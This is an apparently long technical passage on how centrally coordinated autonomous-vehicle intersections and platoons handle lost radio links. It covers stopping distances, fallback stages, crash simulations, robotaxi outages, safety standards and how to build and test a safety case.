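Au, Fok and colleagues (2012), in *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, use the term "point of no return" for the position beyond which a car cannot stop before the intersection. For the car in the example, it lies 25 metres before the conflict area, where paths cross. With a half-second timeout, the car can stop in time only if it is at least 32.5 metres away when the link fails. If the link fails at 30 metres, the car is 22.5 metres away when the timeout ends, and full braking stops it 2.5 metres inside the conflict area, where crossing traffic may hit it.

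The car can avoid this by shortening its timeout as it gets closer. The longest it can safely wait is

(*x* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

where *x* is its distance from the conflict area, *v* its speed and *a* its braking rate. That gives 1 second at 40 metres, a third of a second at 30 metres and nothing at 25. Alternatively, the car can brake gently while it waits. At 2 m/s² for half a second, it needs 29 metres in total instead of 32.5, and if a message arrives after all, it has lost only 1 m/s.

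These distances assume a dry road and brakes that act instantly. A brake delay of 0.2 seconds adds 3 metres, and a surface that halves the braking rate doubles the 25-metre braking distance to 50 metres.

A planner should never let a car pass the last point where it can stop before the intersection unless the car has a complete plan for leaving it. This is easy with reservations, which cover the whole crossing. A planner that sends throttle and brake commands at every step would also have to send a sequence of commands for the car to store and follow out of the intersection if the link fails, and keep that sequence up to date.

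### Finishing the plan, slowing down or stopping

The right response depends on whether the car can still stop and whether it has a valid plan.

| | Valid plan through the intersection | No valid plan |
|---|---|---|
| The car can still stop in time | Follow the plan, unless there is an emergency | Stop before the conflict area |
| The car is past the point of no return | Follow the plan and leave | Avoid other vehicles using sensors alone |

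Once a car has passed the point of no return, finishing the plan is usually safest because the manager has kept other cars out of its way. A car that stops halfway sits in space that others have reserved, and one that slows down leaves late. In the bottom-right case, the car has no plan and no room to stop, which should never happen in a well-designed system.

Slowing down is more useful on the approach to a junction. At 10 m/s the example car needs only 11.1 metres to stop, so it can get closer while the link recovers. Continuing with on-board sensors suits junctions where those sensors can cover the crossing roads.

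Any on-board backup has to be running before the link fails, or its start-up time adds to the stopping distance. *INTERNEURON* (2022) describes software that sends part of a car's computing elsewhere while a simpler version runs on board. If the remote result is late, the car uses the on-board one. The software then sets stricter time limits for the next round to get a faster answer, even if its quality is lower.

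### One breakdown in a tightly timed crossing

A car that finishes its plan relies on every other car doing the same. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated what happens when one car suddenly stops. They chose a random point in an intersection run by their reservation scheme and stopped the first car to cross that point's row or column. Any car that touched a stopped one also stopped, and the simulation ran for another 60 seconds. In total, about 5 cars a second arrived with three lanes in each direction and 10 with six, both near the most the intersection manager could handle.

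Without safety measures, the manager kept granting reservations after a crash. Cars drove into the wreckage because their software treated a coming collision as a planned near miss. With six lanes, the rate of crashes did not fall until more than 70 cars had crashed.

Dresner and Stone then added two measures. The manager stops granting reservations as soon as it learns of the crash, and it repeatedly broadcasts an emergency message. A car that receives the message stays out if it can still stop, even with a reservation. A car already inside starts reacting to its sensors again, but brakes only when it detects an imminent collision. The table gives the average number of cars involved, including the first.

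| Response | Three lanes each way | Six lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| No new reservations, and no car receives the warning | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| 20% of cars receive the warning | 2.44 | 3.15 |
| 40% | 2.28 | 2.90 |
| 60% | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| 80% | 1.71 | 2.30 |
| All cars receive the warning | 1.36 | 1.77 |

Refusing new reservations accounts for most of the improvement, and it works even if no message gets through, because a car without permission stops. It takes about 3 seconds to help because cars that already have reservations keep arriving until then. During those seconds, damage built up as fast as with no response. Dresner and Stone estimated damage from the squares of the crash speeds. When every car received the warning, the damage slowed almost at once and the total was about half as large.

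Every figure in the table includes the car that broke down, so the table understates the effect of missed warnings. With three lanes, the average number of other cars that crash nearly doubles, from 0.36 when every car receives the warning to 0.71 when 80% do.

In the simulation, cars that missed the warning could never receive it, but on a real link a repeated broadcast would reach some of them a moment later. Other cars could also relay it. In the three-car test by Wu and colleagues, the car that received the relayed brake warning kept a gap of at least 22.7 metres.

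Alternatively, the manager could broadcast an "all clear" several times a second, and cars that could still stop would stay out whenever they no longer received it. A lost message would then have the same effect as a warning. But even cars with reservations would stop needlessly whenever a burst of losses outlasted the timeout.

Dresner and Stone argue that telling every car to stop immediately would be more dangerous, because cars that would have cleared the intersection would become obstacles inside it. In a shorter paper with the same title, they add that the manager cannot rely on cancelling reservations either, because a self-interested car has no reason to acknowledge a cancellation. When all cars received the emergency message, more than 60% of incidents involved only the car that broke down.

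These results depend on quick detection. Dresner and Stone assume that a crashed car alerts the manager immediately, using a device like an airbag trigger. With six lanes and no response, about 1.5 more cars crashed every second on average, so a one-second delay in detecting the crash could lead to roughly as many extra crashed cars as the warning prevents. If the crash also damages the car's transmitter, the manager has to detect the crash from cameras, which are probably slower, or from the car's failure to report leaving.

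Dresner and Stone argue that automated traffic could be safer than human driving even if incidents involved an average of 3.23 cars. If crashes today involve only one car each, automation would need to prevent about 70% of them to reduce the number of cars that crash. A 2002 US government report attributed over 95% of crashes to driver error. The argument assumes that automation adds few new crashes through software or radio faults, and it is based on the number of cars involved rather than the number of injuries.

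### Working out escape routes in advance

When a car breaks down, refusing entry does not help other cars that are already inside or too close to stop before entering. If each car improvises, two may swerve into each other, or a third may occupy the only space they could use. Au and colleagues therefore have the manager work out escape routes before it admits a car.

For each request, the manager simulates a list of faults, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power, at every time step of the crossing. For each case, it searches for instructions that keep the remaining cars from colliding. A car can carry on as planned or brake hard while steering in one of seven directions, up to 60 degrees to either side. The manager confirms the request only if it finds a plan for every case and can reserve the space those plans need. Several plans can share the same space, because the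 cars will carry out only one of them.

With eight options per car, *n* cars have 8^*n* combinations. That is 32,768 for five cars and more than a billion for ten, so the search is practical only if few cars are in the intersection at once. The published pseudocode also swaps the values for "stop" and "carry on", so implementations should follow the written description instead.

Au and colleagues state that once an evasion plan starts, any car that has not already collided will avoid a collision. This holds only if the fault is on the list, the manager detects it in time and no second fault occurs at nearly the same time. They omit the proof for lack of space. In their demonstration, two small robots approached on crossing paths and the first lost motor power inside the intersection. The second robot hit it when there was no evasion plan, but turned left and avoided it when there was one.

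The manager sends the instructions by radio after the fault, so they can get lost too. If two cars have to swerve and only one receives its instruction, the other may drive into the space planned for the first. The search reduces this risk by first checking whether each car can carry on, because a car assigned to carry on will do so even if the message never arrives. Reserving escape space also lowers capacity, but Au and colleagues leave measuring that loss to future work.

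### Graceful degradation in platoons

A platoon is a line of automated vehicles that drive close together and share data by radio. When the link gets worse, the vehicles can widen the gaps between them instead of stopping. This is graceful degradation, in which a system falls back in stages to less efficient but still safe ways of operating.

Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann use three main stages in *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance* (2023). A vehicle usually widens its current gap by 25% before moving down a stage.

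| Working links | What the follower uses | Gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| To the leader and the vehicle ahead | Radio data from both | 5 m |
| To the vehicle ahead only | Its radio data and the follower's radar | 15.9 m |
| None that is reliable | The follower's radar | 35.4 m |

While the link works, a following vehicle receives the intended acceleration of the vehicle ahead. When the link fails, it has to estimate that vehicle's motion from radar measurements of distance and relative speed. It can then detect braking only after the braking has begun, so it needs a longer gap.

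Hasan and colleagues simulated a platoon of seven vehicles at 100 km/h, with 400 other vehicles congesting the radio channel. When the platoon kept a fixed 5-metre gap, the last vehicle collided in three of five runs. When the vehicles could change stage, they had no collisions in ordinary driving at any of the 13 timeout settings. Across these settings, the vehicles widened the gap after one to four missed messages in a row (100 to 400 milliseconds) and changed stage after three to six.

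With the shortest timeouts, the gaps between the rear vehicles kept varying between about 10 and 15 metres, which wastes fuel. Longer timeouts gave steadier gaps but made emergency stops from short gaps more dangerous. When each vehicle braked hard as soon as it learned of the hazard, a platoon that started with 5-metre gaps avoided collisions at all four settings that triggered a reaction to the first missed message, but had collisions at seven of the nine slower settings.

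With 10-metre starting gaps, the pattern reversed. Vehicles collided at all four of the fastest settings and at three of the nine slower ones. Hasan and colleagues explain that a wider gap weakens the radio signal, so more messages are lost and the vehicles rely on radar alone. They report only whether each setting led to a collision, so part of the pattern may be chance. The results still suggest that a designer should test the timeout and the gap together.

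The braking method had a clearer effect. In a harder test with shorter gaps, immediate hard braking led to collisions in 44 of 65 runs. In the alternative method, the leader's warning includes a clock time at which to brake hard. Until then, every vehicle that has received the warning brakes gently, except the last, which brakes hard immediately. The shared clock time works like the execution time in Crossroads. This method led to a collision in only 1 of 65 runs. However, waiting 1.12 seconds raises the leader's stopping distance from 60.8 to 79.1 metres, so the method works only if the hazard is far enough ahead.

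Radar works as a backup in a platoon because the vehicle the follower must avoid is directly in front of it. At an intersection, a longer gap protects a car from others in its lane but not from traffic hidden round a corner. An intersection manager could also fall back in stages, first widening the time between crossing cars as reports get older, then admitting cars from one approach at a time, and finally handing over to an ordinary traffic light.

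*Toward Resilient CACC Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Gorospe, Hasan and colleagues) describes short outages as inevitable, so these stages have to be part of normal operation. It is less clear how much performance a system must lose during an outage. *System-Theoretic Framework for Intent Sharing in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls reducing this loss an open problem for several vehicle radio protocols.

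### When every car stops at once

Stopping may be the right choice for one car but still cause trouble when many cars do it at once. A jammer or a failed manager can stop every car in range, and driverless fleets have already blocked city streets by stopping together. Cars behind may brake too late, queues can reach back into the next junction, and ambulances may not get through.

Traffic also takes longer to recover than the outage lasts. Suppose an intersection can handle 2,000 cars an hour and 1,600 arrive. A one-minute stoppage leaves a queue of about 27 cars, and with spare capacity of only 400 cars an hour, the queue takes 4 minutes to clear. If 1,900 arrive, the queue is about 32 cars and takes 19 minutes. False alarms therefore cause the longest delays at rush hour, when the radio channel is also busiest.

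*A Roadside Unit for Infrastructure Assisted Intersection Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists as future work a way to handle a lost connection without a full stop or human help. One possibility is the rule by Alpturer and colleagues that lanes take turns by the clock when no messages arrive. Cars can follow this rule without a manager or a working link, as long as their clocks still agree and their sensors can confirm that the junction is clear.

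### Recovering from a deadlock

Cars that have stopped can also block one another. One car may stop beyond its line because of a positioning error and block an oncoming car that is in its own way. Two cars may also meet head-on in a single open lane. Aoki and Rajkumar (2022), in *A-DRIVE*, propose three rules for deciding which car goes first:

- A car inside the shared stretch of road goes before one outside it.
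- If both are inside, the car that would find it harder to reverse goes first. The difficulty increases with the distance to a passing place and the number of cars behind.
- If both are outside, random numbers decide.

Cars normally exchange this information by radio. If one stops sending, the others treat it as a car without a radio and use waiting time instead. Each car waits for

*a* × *cost* + *R*

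before it reverses, where *cost* measures the difficulty of reversing, *a* is a scale factor and *R* is a small random time that breaks ties. With *a* at 0.1 seconds and costs of 20 and 60, the cars would wait about 2 and 6 seconds. The first one backs out, and the other detects this with its sensors and drives on.

Without radio, a car can detect whether there is a car behind it but not how many are queuing, so the two methods can rank the same cars differently. In Aoki and Rajkumar's design, cars tell one another by radio when to switch methods, but that message may also get lost. If only one car switches, both might wait or both might reverse. The cars' sensors should prevent a collision, but the deadlock could last longer.

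Aoki and Rajkumar simulated a single-lane stretch of 10 to 100 metres with 200 to 800 vehicles an hour in each direction. *A-DRIVE* caused less delay than a rule that always made cars from the lower-priority direction reverse, especially in heavy traffic. That rule is easy to beat because it can make the same car reverse several times. They also did not test a crossroads with queues on every side, where a car may have no room to reverse.

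### Rejoining after an outage

When the link returns, a car should resume its old plan only if it can still reach the intersection within its time window. Otherwise it has to send a new request, because the manager may have given its place to another car.

A manager that has restarted may have lost its list of permissions, and with it the record of which cars still have valid windows. It should admit no cars until the longest window it could have issued has ended and roadside sensors detect no cars in the intersection. In the earlier example of three queuing cars, that takes up to 23 seconds. If cars are stranded in the intersection, the manager should clear them before it admits any others.

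The link may also fail again soon after it returns. In the scheme by Hasan and colleagues, a vehicle checks its link every 0.1 seconds, and one message from the vehicle ahead can be enough to move it up from radar-only operation. A car waiting at a junction loses little by being more cautious, so it could require a second or more of unbroken contact before it rejoins. Each car should also wait a short random time before its first request, so that a queue of cars does not overload the channel by sending requests all at once.

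## Judging whether a system is safe to deploy

An assessor deciding whether to approve a centrally coordinated junction has little direct evidence. Most vehicles that take commands from a central computer drive on private land, and the driverless taxis on public roads make their own driving decisions. Experience with both is useful, but neither has tested an intersection manager in public traffic.

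### Where central control already works

At BMW's Dingolfing plant in Germany, roadside laser scanners track newly built cars while a computer plans their movements, using software from the Swiss company Embotech, and sends them commands by radio. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD has certified Embotech's system, and that a new partnership aims to bring it to more factories, ports and distribution centres. In 2022 German authorities approved a similar system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for a car park at Stuttgart Airport. In some open-pit mines, a control centre assigns routes to driverless haul trucks, which stop if they lose contact.

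Not every driverless fleet on a private site works this way. Walford also describes a contract for Venti Technologies to supply container trucks to a North American railway, starting at two terminals and growing to more than 100 trucks at eight sites by 2027. Walford describes the trucks' sensors and navigation software but mentions no central planner, so the trucks may make most decisions on board.

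The operator of a private site can survey the radio coverage and add antennas until there are no dead spots. It can keep out pedestrians and vehicles without radios. It can also set a low speed limit, which makes it much safer for a car to stop when it loses the signal. A car at 10 km/h that waits half a second and then brakes at 4.5 m/s² stops within 2.2 metres, compared with 32.5 metres at 54 km/h. On a public road, a new building can block the signal, a cyclist can appear from a side street, and a car that stops suddenly may have a human driver close behind it.

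A log of every signal loss at these sites, and of the stop that followed, is still good evidence about the equipment and the stopping software. A low accident rate there is much weaker evidence that the system would be safe at a public junction, because the low speeds and the fence may explain it.

### How far V2X has spread

The US Federal Communications Commission reserved 75 MHz of spectrum for vehicle communication in 1999. In 2020 it gave the lower 45 MHz to Wi-Fi and assigned the other 30 MHz, from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz, to cellular V2X. Its 2024 rules gave operators of the older DSRC radios two years to shut them down. China has assigned 5.905 to 5.925 GHz to cellular V2X. The European Union reserves a band around 5.9 GHz for road safety and allows both kinds of radio.

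These rules affect which evidence an assessor can accept. The road tests in Modena measured packet loss on 802.11p radios. A new junction in the United States or China would have to use cellular radio, so an assessor there can learn little from those loss rates.

Reserving spectrum for vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication does not require carmakers to fit the radios. US regulators proposed requiring them in new cars but withdrew the plan in 2023, and the European Union has no such requirement. In 2024, China chose 20 pilot cities and city groups for a programme to connect vehicles, roads and cloud computers. Toyota began selling cars with V2X in Japan in 2016, and General Motors followed with a Cadillac in 2017. In October 2025, however, Ormándi considered V2X too rare for large tests in real traffic.

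A central planner needs almost every vehicle to take part. If 99% of cars have a working radio, a group of ten contains at least one car without one about 10% of the time. The junction is not ready for public use unless the planner can handle such cars, for example by detecting them with roadside cameras and holding other traffic back.

### When lost or overloaded connections stopped robotaxis

Robotaxis drive with on-board sensors and software, so in principle they do not need a continuous link, though they do use a link to get help. AVSC (2023), an industry guide, defines remote assistance as guidance from a person who does not directly control the vehicle. When a situation exceeds what the software can handle, the vehicle should reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, by itself. Some low-speed shuttles let a person drive them remotely under very limited conditions. BSI's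 *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* covers this practice.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-ride across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm the decision. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting for answers in already congested streets.

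A backlog like this grows quickly. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive, 600 requests are waiting after 20 minutes, and a new one takes ten minutes to reach the front. This can happen even when the radio link works perfectly, so an assessor should ask how many simultaneous requests the remote staff can handle, as well as how reliable the link is.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may need to move such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the operator handles each one separately. This supports some coordination between vehicles, though for clearing a jam rather than timing a crossing.

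The second stoppage was in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when cars run by Baidu's robotaxi service began stalling at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic police officer said that 100 or more cars stalled, according to Reuters (2026). The local fleet had passed 1,000 by late 2024. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) described videos showing that other vehicles had hit stopped robotaxis from behind.

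凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes the stoppage to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed stop in the lane. It also reports that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours and got no useful help from the emergency button or the phone in the car. The police said only that the probable cause was a system failure. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not published the cause, though a customer-service agent had told one passenger it was a network fault.

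If the network explanation is right, the Wuhan cars could drive themselves but still depended on a remote server, because their designers chose to make them stop when the connection failed. The stoppage would then show that stopping in lane is a poor fallback on a fast road, especially when many cars do it together. The San Francisco cars depended on people who had too many requests to answer. Neither stoppage tested central coordination, because no planner set the order or timing of the cars. A junction that needs a message for every crossing would depend on its link more than either fleet did.

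### What the official standards require

Three international standards cover different parts of the problem. ISO 26262, on functional safety, deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The designer rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and whether a person could still control it. In a driverless car nobody can take control, so the designer can't lower the rating on that basis. The standard's list of communication faults includes information that is delayed, lost, out of order or received by only some of the intended receivers, any of which can leave two cars following different plans.

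ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without any equipment failure, such as a building blocking a radio signal. A developer who analyses only equipment failures could therefore miss the most common cause of long gaps in communication. ISO 23374 covers automated valet parking, including systems in which the car park directs the vehicle, and is the closest of the three to central control. It applies to parking facilities, so complying with it does not show that a design is safe at a junction with cross traffic at 50 km/h.

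5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021) applies ISO 26262 to remote driving over a mobile network and to brake warnings between cars, and analyses the timing of network failures. At a junction, such an analysis would have to compare the time needed to detect a failure and stop with the time before the car reaches crossing traffic.

Regulators have also begun to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), manufacturers need a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitoring after deployment. However,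 *ADS IWG*, a plan for later work by the Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems, lists remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the original rules do not address, so a vehicle could meet those rules without anyone having assessed the junction's radio link.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a state television report, it covers self-driving cars, whether or not they need a person ready to take over, but excludes automated parking. The system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. Inspectors examine the manufacturer's safety file, and an independent laboratory then runs its own tests.

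凤凰网科技 reports that a June draft of the standard required a car to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance with its on-board system. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. If it keeps the June requirement, a planner that steers cars by radio could operate in China only if every car could take over by itself at any moment.

### What the safety case must contain

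The safety case starts with a radio link specification based on measurements taken at the junction where the system will be deployed. The specification should also state when those measurements stop being valid. A new tower block, a software update that lengthens messages or a large rise in the number of radios would each require new measurements.

The safety assessment then needs to identify a hazard for every message that can fail. The table lists the main hazards for a junction that uses reservations or direct commands.

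| Message | Failure | Possible result | What the developer must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position report | Late or missing | The planner sends a car into occupied space | The safety buffer covers the longest gap the planner accepts |
| Request to cross | Lost | The car waits, and a queue forms | A car without permission always stops |
| Permission to cross | Arrives too late | The car enters during another car's turn | The car checks the time while it can still stop, and the clocks agree |
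| Cancellation | Applied to the wrong permission | The manager gives away space that a car may still use | The manager matches each cancellation to its permission |
| Speed or braking command | Lost | The car follows an old plan | The car holds a complete plan for stopping or leaving |
| Emergency stop | Reaches only some cars | Cars drive into a crash | Cars that miss it can still detect the obstruction and brake |
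| Any report | False | The planner reserves space for a car that does not exist, or misplaces a real one | Roadside sensors check what vehicles report |

Ormándi carried out a broader failure mode and effects analysis of automated intersections and vehicles with V2X. In this method, an analyst works out how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. Ormándi included hardware faults and environmental effects as well as software. Hardware and environment matter because a perfect message exchange cannot help if water gets into the antenna connector or a truck parks in front of the antenna.

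Assessors can also use Ormándi's comparison of designs to decide which hazards to check first. Complete loss of control is a problem for designs with a central computer, while designs that use grid reservations or planned trajectories need cars to follow their paths strictly. In those designs, a car on a wet road can cause a conflict even if every message arrives, so the hazard list must include more than radio failures. Ormándi concludes that the control algorithm must prevent collisions even when communication fails, and recommends a fallback that uses the vehicles' own sensors.

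Assessing parts one at a time can miss causes that disable several at once. The San Francisco power cut put the traffic lights out and flooded remote staff with requests at the same moment. At a managed junction, one power cut could stop the intersection manager, the roadside sensors and the backup traffic light. If a developer had calculated the chance of all three failing by multiplying their separate failure rates, the result would be far too low.

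The case should therefore list the common causes, including power cuts, jamming, an overloaded channel and clock errors, and show what still works under each one. The developer should replay recorded losses from all vehicles together, and cut off the whole junction at rush hour as well as single cars. The developer should also prove separately that the fallback works under the same conditions, for cars at every stage of the crossing, including those that can no longer stop, and with human drivers behind them. Wuhan is a good reason to include human drivers, because a car that stops correctly by its own rules can still be hit from behind.

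The safety case should also cover the people who help vehicles remotely. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a French government guide, treats remote intervention as one of the functions that contribute to safe operation. If the developer relies on a person to clear a blocked junction, the assessor needs to see the staffing levels, the longest waiting time and what happens when that person's connection also fails.

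### How a small chance adds up over a year

A failure that occurs once in a million crossings sounds rare, but a busy junction gets through a million crossings in weeks. If each crossing has a probability *p* of a dangerous event and *N* vehicles cross in a year, the expected number of events is *Np*. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A hypothetical junction handles 20,000 vehicles a day, or 7.3 million a year. The other inputs below are also hypothetical.

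| Chance per crossing | Expected events a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 7.3 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.73 | 52% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.073 | 7% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0073 | 0.7% |

A city with a hundred such junctions would need the level of safety in the table's last row just to have about an even chance of a year without an event. The planner that had 3 collisions among 10,000 simulated cars at its strictest setting would, at the same rate, have about 2,200 collisions a year at this junction. That simulation used unrealistically heavy traffic, so the figure is not a forecast.

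The chance of an event per crossing is easier to examine in parts. Suppose a dangerously long radio silence affects one crossing in 1,000, the fallback fails in one of every 10,000 such silences, and another vehicle is in the way one time in 10. Multiplying these gives a chance of one in 100 million per crossing, or 0.073 events a year at about 7.3 million crossings a year.

Now suppose that 1% of the silences come from a cause that also disrupts the fallback, such as a power cut, and that the fallback then fails one time in 10. Its average failure rate becomes

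0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011

or about one in 900. The expected number of events rises elevenfold, to 0.8 a year. The other 99% of silences hardly matter any more. An assessor with limited time should spend it on that 1%.

Such small probabilities are almost impossible to prove by watching traffic. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the chance is below one in 100 million would take 300 million crossings without an event, or 41 years at this junction. Testing the parts separately is more practical. Showing that the fallback fails less than once in 10,000 silences takes 30,000 forced silences without a failure, which a simulator can run quickly. On a track, the same tests would take 300 days at 100 a day.

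The assessor also has to decide what rate is acceptable. The junction's own crash record is one reasonable starting point, since the Chinese standard also uses a human driver as its minimum. If a junction with this traffic now has two crashes a year, its rate is about one crash per 3.7 million crossings. The comparison should use crashes of similar severity and include any new kind of accident the planner makes possible, such as several cars hitting a stopped one in a tightly timed crossing.

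### What each kind of test can establish

Simulation is the only practical way to try thousands of combinations of traffic, radio outages and timing. It can find dangerous cases and compare designs, but it can't show that the real site behaves like the model. A developer who presents only simulated results has shown that the design can work, but not that it will work at the junction where it will be used.

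Mixed-reality tests put real vehicles and radios among simulated traffic. In Ormándi's system, a real roadside radio broadcasts the messages that simulated cars would send. Each real car has a digital copy that moves with it in the simulation, so simulated cars can react to it. A tester can therefore create a near-collision between a real car and a simulated one.

The radio conditions are still partly artificial. To imitate distance, Ormándi's system lowers the transmitter's power for simulated cars that are further away. With this adjustment, the average received signal differed from the simulated target by 19% to 31%, compared with 77% to 81% at constant power. The remaining error may still be large. Signal strength is usually measured on a logarithmic scale, and if the percentages refer to that scale, a 19% difference from a typical reading of −70 dBm is about 13 decibels, or a factor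 of 20 in power.

Ormándi also based the timing of the added radio noise on simulated losses. The tests can therefore show how real equipment responds to interference, but how often such interference occurs has to be measured at the junction. Ormándi's trial was also too short to estimate the rate of a rare failure.

Closed-track trials show whether a car stops in the calculated distance on a wet surface, how long its brakes take to act, and whether its sensors detect a stopped car in time. *System of Systems Safety Analysis and Evaluation in ZalaZONE* describes a project in which students defined scenarios for a road intersection, identified the dangerous situations and tested them at a Hungarian proving ground. The results showed how to improve a sensor design. Tracks are useful for finding such weaknesses because a few dozen runs can reveal a design error, but that is too few to show that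 a failure is rarer than one in a million. Tracks are also usually open ground, so radio range there will be better than between tall buildings.

A limited trial at the real junction has to come last. The planner can first run without controlling anything, while the existing traffic light keeps controlling traffic and the developer compares the planner's decisions with what the vehicles did. This tests the link, the sensors and the planner's estimates of vehicle positions. It doesn't test how vehicles respond to the planner's commands, so the next stage needs a few controlled vehicles, low speeds and large gaps between vehicles.

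### Monitoring after the junction opens

The safety case contains predictions that the operator can check. If it assumes a dangerous loss of radio contact in one crossing in 1,000, a junction with 20,000 crossings a day should have about 20 a day. Sixty in one day would be far outside normal variation, and the operator should widen the gaps between vehicles or return to the traffic light until it finds the cause. The safety case should set the limit that triggers this response before the junction opens, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running.

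Fallback failures are too rare to monitor in the same way. With 20 silences a day and one failure in every 10,000, the first failure would take about 500 days on average. The operator therefore has to record near misses, such as cars that stopped with less room than planned, and every time several cars lost contact together. It should also keep the raw messages and clock times from both the vehicles and the manager, because records from one side alone cannot show whether a message was sent late, lost on the way or ignored.

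The case should also set the conditions for restarting after a serious failure. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China resumed robotaxi authorisations in July 2026 after suspending them over the Wuhan stoppage. Baidu's cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. Restarting in quieter areas was sensible, but without a published cause, outsiders could not judge whether the same failure could recur. For a junction, an independent assessor should see the cause, the correction and a repeat of the failed scenario before the planner takes control again.
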